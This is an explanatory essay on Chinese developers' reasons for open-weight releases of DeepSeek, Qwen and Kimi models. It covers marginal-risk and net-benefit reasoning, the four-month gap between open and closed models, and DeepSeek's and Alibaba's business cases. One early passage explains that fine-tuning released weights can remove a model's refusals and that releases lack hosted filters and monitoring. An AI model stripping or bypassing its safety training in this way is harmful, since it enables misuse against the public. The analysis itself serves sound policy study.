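# How Chinese developers justify open-weight releases of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models

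## What open weights are, and how the risk of releasing them is weighed

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training the model on text. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface (API). Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have become leading publishers of these models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that Chinese developers of open models accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

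A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away something that cost a great deal to train, and it cannot take the files back if somebody misuses them. The three companies have still defended the practice, citing open research, cheap access, the sale of other services and China's standing in technology. The strength of these arguments depends on what a release includes and how one counts the harm that may follow.

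### What the downloader gains and the developer gives up

The files contain the finished model, so a user with enough hardware can run it without an account and without sending data to the developer. This matters in fields such as healthcare and finance, where confidentiality rules may forbid passing records to a third party. In practice, hardware limits which models a user can run. Alibaba's Qwen3 family starts at 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer has, so a typical user of the largest models rents access to them from a hosting company.

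Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on their own examples. This can specialize a general model in one language or trade. DeepSeek did something similar with other companies' weights in January 2025, when it trained smaller Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family) to imitate its much larger R1, so that people could get R1's style of reasoning from models that cost less to run.

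Further training can also remove a model's refusals. A model declines to help with a cyberattack because its developer trained it to, and the effects of that training are in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model to comply. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the distinctive properties of open models, but adds that a closed model has a similar weakness if its developer lets customers fine-tune it.

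Many developers also protect a hosted model with separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and with usage records that let staff spot abusive accounts. A release of the weights does not include these protections. DeepSeek acknowledged this in its December 2026 risk policy, as 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

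The developer cannot recall a release. It can stop offering the files, but existing copies go on working and users can pass them to one another. Restrictions on who may download are hard to enforce, as Meta found when the first LLaMA leaked in March 2023. Kapoor and colleagues see room for some oversight, since companies that specialise in hosting open models know which models their customers use and could agree with the developer to moderate their use. This would not cover copies on private machines. The developer is also at a commercial disadvantage because it generally does not see the questions and feedback that a closed competitor uses to improve its next version.

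### Open weights and open source

Chinese companies and newspapers usually call these releases "open source", even though some open-weight licences restrict how the models can be used, which open-source software licences do not. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, and Alibaba allowed only research use of some sizes of its 2024 Qwen2.5. Both companies later loosened their terms. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, both standard licences that allow almost any use. Moonshot modified the MIT licence for Kimi K2 so that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model. Some open-source advocates objected to this condition, though it is a light one.

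Open-weight models also differ from open-source ones in what the developer publishes. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, has a stricter definition for AI that also calls for the training data and code, according to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Most open-weight models do not meet it. Meinhardt and colleagues credit DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot with releasing weights, architecture, code and technical reports, but list no training data for any of them. Without that data, outside researchers can test how a model behaves but cannot trace a bias to its source or check whether benchmark answers leaked into training, which limits one of the benefits usually claimed for openness.

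### The three companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded. He still held 67.4% of DeepSeek in November 2026, when its latest fundraising implied a value of $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). DeepSeek's revenue is small relative to that valuation, and estimates of it are uncertain. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* gave about 475 million yuan for the first seven months of 2026, or roughly $120 million a year on average. In September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* put the annual rate at $1 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources and are consistent only if sales rose very steeply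 in the middle of the year. DeepSeek's main models are V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025), V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026), with a cheaper V4.1 Flash released in September 2026.

Qwen comes from Alibaba Cloud, China's leading cloud provider and a division of the publicly listed Alibaba Group. Alibaba Cloud earns its money by selling computing and software to companies and governments, and it offers Qwen as part of those systems. The first version appeared in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, followed by Qwen2 (June 2024), Qwen2.5 (September 2024) and Qwen3 (April 2025). Alibaba does not release the weights of every Qwen model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities, lists Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (spring 2026) as available only through an API.

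Moonshot AI is a private start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Meinhardt and colleagues valued it at about $4 billion in December 2025. Ten months later, *Warum OpenAI und Anthropic, wenn man DeepSeek haben kann?*, published on the German retail-investor site wallstreet-online, gave a figure of about $50 billion without naming a source. Moonshot has no cloud business like Alibaba's, and it depends on moving users of its free models to paid services. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April 2026. Kimi K3, also from 2026, has a stricter licence.

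### Marginal risk and net benefit

A model that can write a convincing phishing email is not for that reason dangerous to publish. Criminals write such emails already, and mail filters catch many of them whoever the author is. What matters is the difference the release makes, which is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm in the world with the release − harm in the world without it

This way of counting risk comes from American academic work of the early 2020s, above all a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, several of the same researchers had already written a policy brief urging officials to judge open models against closed models or older technology. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues sets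 out six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of the harm happens anyway, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

The results differ sharply by threat. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because security teams have long had similar tools and can use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because open image models can be fine-tuned on one person's face and run on a phone without the filters that closed services use. They also checked seven existing studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Those gaps left the added risk unproven but did not show that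 the models were safe. The judgement on software flaws also depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on stronger models not upsetting the balance between attack and defence. It dates from the time of Llama 2, so the analysis would have to be redone before applying it to a 2026 model.

Marginal risk alone cannot tell a company whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say plainly that their framework has no means of trading risks against benefits, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The benefits they describe are real but qualified. Outsiders gain a say in what a model may do, researchers can study a fixed version that no company will withdraw, and smaller firms can build products without depending on one supplier, although the market for chips stays as concentrated as before. A net-benefit test sets these against the harm:

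benefit with the release − benefit without it > harm with the release − harm without it

The assessment then depends on what "without it" means. Suppose a company wants to publish a new model. All figures here are invented. In the world with the release, harm of the relevant kind comes to $124 million a year and benefit to $68 million.

| World used as the baseline | Harm there | Benefit there | Harm added | Benefit added | Balance |
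|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software only | 100 | 0 | 24 | 68 | +44 |
| The same, plus closed models behind filters | 110 | 50 | 14 | 18 | +4 |
| The same, plus older open-weight models | 118 | 64 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

The release passes the test easily against a world without language models, passes narrowly against a world with closed ones, and fails against a world that already has older open models. These figures are invented, and others could give different results. In general, though, the more that is already available in the baseline, the smaller both the added harm and the added benefit, so a developer has to measure both against the same baseline. Combining the harm from the bottom row (6) with the benefit from the top row (68) would make almost any release look good. Developers make this mistake if they count everything open models have done for science but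 only the latest increment of risk.

The bottom row is closest to the definition, since closed models and older open ones will exist whatever the company decides. But if each new model is compared only with the best open model before it, ten releases can each add 6 and together add 60, and no single decision accounts for the total. A company that could run the new model as a hosted service has another baseline, which is the same model behind filters. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that comparison too, and warn against assuming that the filters work.

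### How far open models trail closed ones

The choice between these baselines would matter less if open models were years behind, but Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap was about four months. Its estimate uses an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average, or six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the earlier model. The gap in index scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Kimi K2.6, released three days before GPT-5.5, scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 158.2 for GPT-5.5.

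The true gap is probably wider than Epoch's estimate. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes don't release their strongest models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though even twice Epoch's estimate would be well under a year. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

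A lag this short weakens the claim that a release adds little. If open models trailed by five years, a new one would offer nothing that criminals had not long been able to get, and banks, software vendors and police would have had five years to adjust. With a four-month lag, the best open release gives people uncontrolled access to abilities that were at the frontier four months earlier and had until then been available mostly through filtered models. The older open models in the bottom row of the table lack these abilities. Defenders have had only a few months with the closed versions to find and fix the weaknesses those models can exploit, and many organisations take longer than that to install a security update.

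A developer can answer that a short lag also means a closed model can already do everything the new open one can, and more. This argument holds to the extent that criminals can get past the closed model's filters and account checks. A better argument is that if a rival is about to release an equally strong open model, one company's restraint delays the harm by only weeks. Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, so it doesn't measure how close the open developers are to one another. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with both the best open and the best closed models.

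## DeepSeek: open research, low prices and Chinese originality

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, seldom speaks in public, and outsiders know his reasons for publishing weights mainly from two conversations. The first was a July 2024 interview with Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, which the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk published in English as *Deepseek*. The second was a meeting of about four hours on 20 May 2026 with investors who were buying into the company, and a transcript began to circulate in July. At the time of the interview, DeepSeek was a small laboratory funded by High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. By the time the transcript came out, it was valued at more than $50 billion. Liang described openness mainly as a matter of culture in 2024, and in 2026 he also defended it as good business.

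### Why publish an invention

When Waves interviewed Liang, DeepSeek had just released its V2 model and described a new memory-saving technique that any rival could copy. The interviewer asked how a company that gives away its inventions protects itself from competitors. Liang answered that secrecy only delays them, and that OpenAI's closed models could not stop others from catching up. He saw DeepSeek's value in its staff, whose work gives them know-how that rivals cannot download.

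He added that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing papers and weights, and that engineers take pride in seeing other people build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earned the company respect. This helps with hiring. The people behind V2 were mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and a small company can offer them a public reputation even if it lacks the resources of ByteDance or Tencent.

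Some evidence supports the argument about staff. The memory-saving technique began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months getting it to work. A competitor could copy the design without gaining the team likely to produce the next one.

The argument about short-lived leads is weaker. Liang told the same interviewer that copying takes time and money. He gave the example of Nvidia, whose chips hold no secrets in theory but are hard for other companies to match. A secret can therefore be valuable while it lasts. In 2026 he said that the only lasting differences between model companies are time, cost and user experience, and that being a few months earlier matters. Closed developers make their money from a lead of about that size, which Epoch AI estimated at four months.

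DeepSeek had little business to lose by publishing its work in 2024, since it had no consumer product and had hardly thought about making money. A start-up that depended on API sales would lose some of them whenever another company offered the same model. High-Flyer wanted DeepSeek to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities), as 于 (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, and kept funding it. Liang told Waves that the problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips.

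The interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would follow OpenAI and the French company Mistral, which had both moved from open to closed models. Liang said it would not, because building a strong technical ecosystem first was more important. He wanted DeepSeek to supply the underlying models and other companies to make the products for businesses and consumers. Fortune (2026) later reported that open release had won DeepSeek support from developers short of resources, particularly outside the United States and Europe. It also credited DeepSeek with building on Qwen's momentum to bring other Chinese laboratories into open release, and said that even OpenAI felt pushed to publish an open model, gpt-oss.

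### Contributing and following

Liang also argued that Chinese technology companies had spent thirty years making money by applying inventions from elsewhere, and that a richer China ought to contribute some of its own. He considered the gap between originality and imitation more important than the one or two years by which Chinese AI is often said to trail American AI, and he thought China would always be a follower if it kept imitating.

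Liang based this on an estimate of how much extra computing power followers need. Most Chinese companies in 2024 were building on the design of Meta's Llama. He estimated that the best Chinese work needed twice the computing power of the best foreign work because its model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because it learned less from the same data, making four times the computing power for the same result. A company that cannot buy enough chips has a strong reason to look for better designs, regardless of national pride.

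Liang attributed Nvidia's lead to a whole community of Western researchers and firms who see the next generation of technology coming and plan for it together. Chinese chipmakers struggled, he said, because they lacked such a community and got their information second-hand. If Chinese laboratories publish their findings, those chipmakers can learn from them directly.

This is a good reason to publish research, but it doesn't settle whether to publish weights, because a detailed paper with code would tell a chip designer most of what they need to know. Publishing the weights lets outsiders check the paper's claims and build products on the model, which helps DeepSeek's reputation and the ecosystem Liang wanted. It also helps American companies as much as Chinese ones. That didn't seem to trouble Liang, since he thought V2 had surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined in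 as a contributor.

By 2026 his national argument had shifted towards production. He told the investors that Chinese companies would probably become the world's largest and cheapest suppliers of AI, as they had in other industries. He also wanted to help make Chinese chips usable. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked meeting, he was buying them mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. Meanwhile, the government had also come to endorse open models.

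### The price war of May 2024

DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. According to the Waves article, this was about one-seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth of that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

Suppose a retailer uses a model to sort 20,000 customer messages a day, and each message is 500 tokens long, including instructions. That is 10 million tokens a day, or 300 million in a 30-day month. The model replies with a one-word label, so nearly all the tokens are input.

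| Model | Yuan per million tokens | Monthly bill in yuan | In dollars (2024 rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1 | 300 | about 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 7 | about 2,100 | about 290 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 70 | about 21,000 | about 2,900 |

A job that needed long answers would cost more, because providers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

Liang attributed the low price to two changes in the model's design. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token in the chip's memory. Long documents and many simultaneous users fill that memory, and a full chip cannot serve another user even if it has computing power to spare. One of the changes, multi-head latent attention (MLA), stores a compressed version of these numbers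 and reconstructs what the model needs from it. According to the Waves article, MLA cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design requires.

For example, a hypothetical server with 100 gigabytes free for this purpose could hold 10 conversations at once if each normally needed 10 gigabytes. MLA would cut that to between 0.5 and 1.3 gigabytes each, making room for roughly 77 to 200 conversations. In practice the gain would be smaller, because computing power would eventually become the limit.

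The other change reduces the amount of computation. DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek's own version of this design lowered the cost of each token further.

Liang said that he had worked out his costs and set a price slightly above them. DeepSeek's principle was neither to subsidise its customers nor to make exorbitant profits. He denied trying to take customers from anyone, and said he thought AI should be affordable to everyone. The reaction surprised him. Zhipu AI, another Chinese start-up, cut the price of only an entry-level product five days later. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then lowered their prices too. Liang believed the large companies had much higher costs than his and were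 selling at a loss, as Chinese internet companies had often done to win users.

Nobody outside the company could check this account of its costs. The Waves article called DeepSeek profitable, but that can only mean that it sold tokens for more than they cost to produce, since High-Flyer was still paying for the research. The published design does make the claim plausible. Low prices don't require open weights, since ByteDance, whose models Liang later described as closed, matched DeepSeek's price. Open weights do give customers some protection against later price increases, because another company can host the same model if DeepSeek raises its price too far.

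### What Liang told the investors

The record of the 2026 meeting comes from a leaked recording that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed, and the published versions differ. Tencent Tech, a Chinese news outlet, split the meeting into 118 separate remarks. An English version with commentary by Wu, in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, contains the phrase "Not open-sourcing is the same" where the fuller Chinese text has Liang talking about open-sourcing. The fuller text also has gaps. Where Liang compares DeepSeek with a company whose openness seemed to him reluctant, asterisks replace the company's name.

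Some evidence suggests the transcript is genuine. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the transcript's main point, that Liang was telling investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. The newsletter writer Linas compared an English transcription with the Chinese text and found that the details kept proving accurate. ChinaTalk relayed reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which would be an odd response to a forgery. The transcript is therefore a fairly safe guide to his general position, but less so to his exact words.

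An English version published by 36Kr appears to overstate the funding figures tenfold, possibly because Chinese counts large amounts in units of 100 million. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China that printed the Chinese beside its translation, reported that DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation of 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Liang put in 20 billion yuan and Tencent 10 billion. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, also reported a total of 50 billion yuan, with 40% from Liang.

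Liang said that DeepSeek had no performance targets and little hierarchy, and that its people were held together by a shared wish to make something useful to humanity. He thought this purpose required open release. To show how his staff felt, he said they had been unhappy when DeepSeek priced one model high because it feared too much demand, and had cheered in the company's group chat when he cut the price to a quarter of that.

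He then made a business argument that he had not made in 2024. AI might one day account for a tenth of the world's economy, and he thought no company could keep a market that large to itself. A company seeking 5% of world output would lose to one content with 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share became too small to sustain a business. A company that wanted to succeed therefore had to show restraint, and open release was one way to do so.

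This reasoning works only if customers can easily change suppliers. Wu objects that they can easily change models, but their files, accounts and approval procedures are on platforms that are much harder to leave. If so, cheap open models would reduce the profits of model companies but leave those of Microsoft or Google largely intact.

### How DeepSeek earns money from a free model

DeepSeek earns most of its income from businesses that pay for API access to its models. ChinaTalk notes that it earns nothing when customers install the MIT-licensed weights on their own machines. Liang mentioned business revenue of a few hundred million dollars in 2026, though only as a supposition, and thought that about $1 billion would cover all the company's costs, including research. If The Information's September report of a $1 billion annual revenue rate is right, DeepSeek reached that level sooner than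 he expected. He regarded the consumer chatbot as purely an expense and kept it running because it might prove useful later.

The investors wanted to know why other companies would not host the same model and take these customers. Liang believed that other companies could not run it as cheaply and would make nothing at DeepSeek's price. That price is high enough for DeepSeek to recover the cost of its hardware in about ten months. Over a working life of five years, each yuan spent on hardware then brings in six, which is why he also spoke of a sixfold profit.

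On Liang's own figures, a host with twice DeepSeek's costs needs 20 months to recover the cost of its hardware if it charges the same price, and one with triple the costs needs 30. He advised the investors to write off Nvidia's chips over five years and Huawei's over three at most, so the table uses both periods.

| Host's cost compared with DeepSeek's | Months to recover the hardware | Earned per yuan of hardware, 3 years | Earned per yuan of hardware, 5 years |
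|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 times | 20 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 times | 30 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 times | 40 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 60 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Over five years, a host using Nvidia chips would double its money even if its costs were three times DeepSeek's, and would break even at six times. A host using Huawei chips would break even at a little under four times. Liang said that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were probably several times his own, which may or may not be enough to eliminate their profit. The break-even points would be lower if the table included interest and idle machines. They might also change depending on whether Liang measured the ten months in revenue or in profit, which Wu notes he never made clear.

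Liang accepted that his argument had a limit. If DeepSeek sought a hundredfold profit, a competitor with twenty times its costs could undercut it. DeepSeek can therefore release its models openly and still earn money as long as its prices stay modest, though even modest prices leave a high margin. Liang also told the investors that demand hardly responds to price, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue, and he offered this as a measure of the company's restraint. But at twice the price, a host with three times DeepSeek's costs would recover the cost of its hardware in 15 months and customers could switch to it, so DeepSeek may be giving up less than he thinks.

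The sixfold figure is consistent with one that DeepSeek published in February 2025. ChinaTalk quotes it as a daily income of $562,027 from R1, about six and a half times cost, for a profit of 545%. That income was probably a theoretical figure that assumed all traffic paid R1's full price. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the small margin above cost that Liang described in 2024, though DeepSeek's costs may have fallen faster than its prices. When an investor wrote in the meeting's chat that a ten-month payback was too profitable, Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

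His margin depends on keeping costs below everyone else's, yet he said he would gladly help rivals, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, run his models. He did not expect to lose his advantage by doing so. He thought large companies find it hard to organise the necessary engineering and small ones lack the people, so a company of DeepSeek's size is in the best position. That may be true for now, but hosting companies have every reason to improve their engineering, and DeepSeek is helping them do it.

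### Owner funding, the lag and misuse

Liang could treat openness as culture, put research first and ignore the consumer market because High-Flyer funded DeepSeek without asking for a return. His pricing argument depends less on that funding, since DeepSeek sells its tokens above cost. Liang said that keeping the team together was the company's one essential interest, and that the 2026 funding round had eased his worry about it by giving employees valuable share options. He had told Waves in 2024 that the team was what protected DeepSeek, and that publishing gave technical people a sense of accomplishment. By 2026 that sense of accomplishment was evidently not enough to keep them. The share options also give employees a reason to care about revenue, but Liang still controls the company, so for now its openness depends mostly on his preferences.

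Other reasons for openness depend on being behind. A company that trails gives away less when it publishes, because closed competitors already offer something better. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of American computing power and was six months to two years behind. He said the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China. He hoped to cut the lag to as little as three months. ChinaTalk observes that it suits a follower to believe the race is far from over. A company that is catching up has a similar reason to believe that a closed lead is only temporary, though a leader may see it differently.

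The sources differ in emphasis on whether DeepSeek would publish its strongest models. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that the company was likely to keep its most advanced models open. Wu translates the same remark as saying the strongest model "may also" be open. The Chinese word, 可能, allows both readings, and both are weaker than the flat promise Liang gave in 2024. He explained that he saw no necessary benefit in closing a model. Seven months after the meeting, DeepSeek's risk policy made the release of its most capable models depend on an assessment.

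He also said that DeepSeek had lost nothing by being open. Wu replies that nobody can know this, because there is no closed DeepSeek to compare it with. Open release has made the company famous and its models widely used but easy to replace. A large number of downloads does not show that many businesses depend on the models.

Liang did not address misuse in the reasons he gave in either year. ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's mission statement left out safety, and wrote after the 2026 leak that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of conversation. This is limited evidence about what Liang believes, since the investors mostly wanted to hear about chips and revenue, but it affects his argument. When he said that publishing costs nothing, he meant that it costs DeepSeek nothing, yet he counted the benefits to society as a whole: cheap access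 for everyone and higher productivity in every industry that adopts the models. A net-benefit justification would also need to include harm to society, for example from criminals who use the same cheap access. The closest the meeting came to discussing a fault in the models was a question about hallucination, the tendency to state false things confidently. Liang called it a product problem that DeepSeek would fix, though not as a priority.

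## Alibaba: Qwen as a source of cloud customers

Unlike DeepSeek, which has to earn its income from the models it gives away, Alibaba sells computing power, and its executives defend open weights as a way to find customers for it. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's open releases, wrote in a 2024 post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, that open release had helped Alibaba sell its models because the developers who tried them were "mainly the core engineers at our potential customers". Cao, in *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models*, contrasted this with the view of Robin Li, head of the rival company Baidu, who kept his own model closed because he thought open release was not cost-effective. Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published Cao's article.

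### Free models, applications and computing

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, and Eddie Wu, its chief executive, make a broader version of Lin's argument. Free models let more people build applications, those applications need computing power to run, and Alibaba sells that computing power. In February 2025, Tsai called open source a "game changer" for spreading applications, according to a company article (Alibaba, 2025). Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that the company would keep releasing Qwen openly and wanted to make it the "operating system of the AI era".

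The comparison with an operating system is only partly right, because Qwen has a much weaker hold on its users than Windows does. Programs written for Windows don't run elsewhere without extra work. By contrast, the Qwen team tells developers to call the model through OpenAI's software library, so they can switch an application from OpenAI's models to Qwen, or back, with small changes to its code. Even within Alibaba, some teams preferred Meta's Llama well into 2024, and some apps later used DeepSeek's R1, according to The Information.

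Tsai's argument depends on customers running their applications on Alibaba's machines, even if they are not loyal to Qwen. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in early 2026, he divided the companies that publish open models into two types. Pure-play developers only make models and struggle to charge for something they give away. "Full-stack" companies, among which he counted Alibaba and Google, also own data centres and applications and can make money from those. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our Qwen model is open source, but we also run our cloud business." He added that Alibaba was already making money because people trained and ran their models on its infrastructure.

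The distinction favors Alibaba, and DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. DeepSeek has no cloud business like Alibaba's, but Liang says it earns money from open models because it can run them more cheaply than other hosts. Tsai's warning applies more strongly to a company without that advantage.

Alibaba also presents open models as a help to poorer markets, where the fees for closed models would keep people out, and points out that Qwen supports 119 languages and dialects. A free model removes the licence fee and spares a country from training a large model from scratch, which takes specialists as well as money. Users still have to pay for hardware and for engineers to adapt the model, and Alibaba's 2025 examples come mostly from places with plenty of both. Univa, a Korean start-up with 15 staff, cut its costs by 30%, and researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington used Qwen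 to develop a strong model for under $50. That sum can only have covered the extra training, since Alibaba had already paid for the base model.

### From a download to a cloud bill

An engineer at an insurance company might want software that reads claims. She downloads a small Qwen model and tries it on her own computer, which earns Alibaba nothing. If the results are promising, she fine-tunes the model on the company's past claims. This takes powerful chips for a few hours or days. She may rent them from Alibaba Cloud, but this is a small, one-time bill.

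Most of the money comes after the software goes into use, because the model then runs for every claim. The insurer can rent chips from Alibaba by the hour and run its own copy of the model, or pay Alibaba for each token the model reads and writes. It may also store its claims on Alibaba's servers and later move to a larger Qwen model for difficult cases. In a passage Alibaba quoted, Fortune's editors expected developers trained on Qwen to join Alibaba's cloud for similar reasons.

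The insurer can take its business elsewhere at any of these steps. It may already own suitable machines, or its records may be on a rival's cloud, where it can load the same weights. NVIDIA offers software for fine-tuning Qwen3.8 and running the result on NVIDIA chips anywhere, and Alibaba earns nothing from that use unless the chips are in its data centres. The insurer can also replace Qwen with another model, but this costs Alibaba little if the insurer rents Alibaba's chips, since Alibaba charges by the hour whichever model runs on them.

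Whether a free release pays therefore depends on how many users end up as customers. Alibaba breaks even when the share of users who pay it reaches

(customers if closed ÷ users if open) × (profit per customer if closed ÷ profit per customer if open)

The second fraction accounts for the lower price that results when other hosts can also offer an open model. The figures in this table are invented.

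| | Small model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Customers if closed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Users if open | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Profit per customer, closed compared with open | equal | double |
| Share of users who must pay Alibaba | 1% | 67% |

Alibaba gives up very little by releasing its small models, because few people would pay for a small closed model when they can download a similar one from another developer. It gives up more by releasing its largest models. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Kimi K2, so nearly everyone who uses it will pay somebody to run it. If Alibaba publishes the weights, it has to compete with every other host for those customers.

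Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max addresses this problem by requiring a company that sells access to the model, or a coding assistant based on it, to get a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million a year, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has the standard Apache 2.0 licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) called the small model a way of acquiring customers and predicted that any successful business would eventually have to pay Alibaba. That prediction is too broad, because the same article notes that the threshold does not apply to internal use. A bank with billions in revenue could run Qwen3.8-Max for its own staff without paying. The clause mainly restricts large hosting companies, the competitors most able to undercut Alibaba's price.

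### What the download and revenue figures show

Alibaba has published a running total of downloads and of derivative models, which are the versions that other people have made by adapting Qwen.

| Date of the figures | Downloads | Derivative models | Downloads per derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 600 million | over 170,000 | about 3,500 |
| February 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | about 5,000 |
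| August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 | about 10,000 |

Downloads rose about fivefold in eleven months, while derivatives did not quite double. This may be because more people now use Qwen unmodified, or because automated systems repeatedly download the same files. Downloads are also a poor measure of how widely the largest models are used. Qwen3.8-Max had 978 downloads in a month on Hugging Face at one point after its release, but a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it.

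In September 2025 Alibaba said that more than a million people and companies had used Qwen on Model Studio, its platform for developers. This figure comes closer to measuring how many downloaders become paying customers, but Alibaba did not say how many of these users had downloaded the weights first or how many were paying.

Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 26% year on year in the quarter to June 2025 and 34% in the next. In the quarter to September 2026, revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% to 60.97 billion yuan, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, a Reuters report. Alibaba had recently reorganised its divisions, so this figure may not cover exactly the same business as the earlier ones. Revenue from AI-related products at least doubled year on year for the thirteenth quarter running, reaching 17.92 billion yuan, according to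 Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*.

Cloud revenue rose 53% to 60.97 billion yuan, an increase of about 21 billion. AI-related revenue at least doubled to 17.92 billion, so it added at least 8.96 billion. If all of it falls within the cloud division, a rough estimate is that AI products account for more than 40% of the division's growth.

They do not show how much of this came from Qwen's open weights. Recurring spending by Alibaba's outside customers rose 67%, which the company attributed largely to wider adoption of AI-related products, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026). Those products can include chips rented to run DeepSeek. Most of Alibaba's AI cloud revenue came from renting out chips, according to the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*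 (April 2026). Alibaba also said that demand was spreading beyond AI laboratories to car makers, banks and biotechnology firms, which implies that the laboratories had been important customers. The laboratories train their own models and would have needed chips whether or not Qwen was free.

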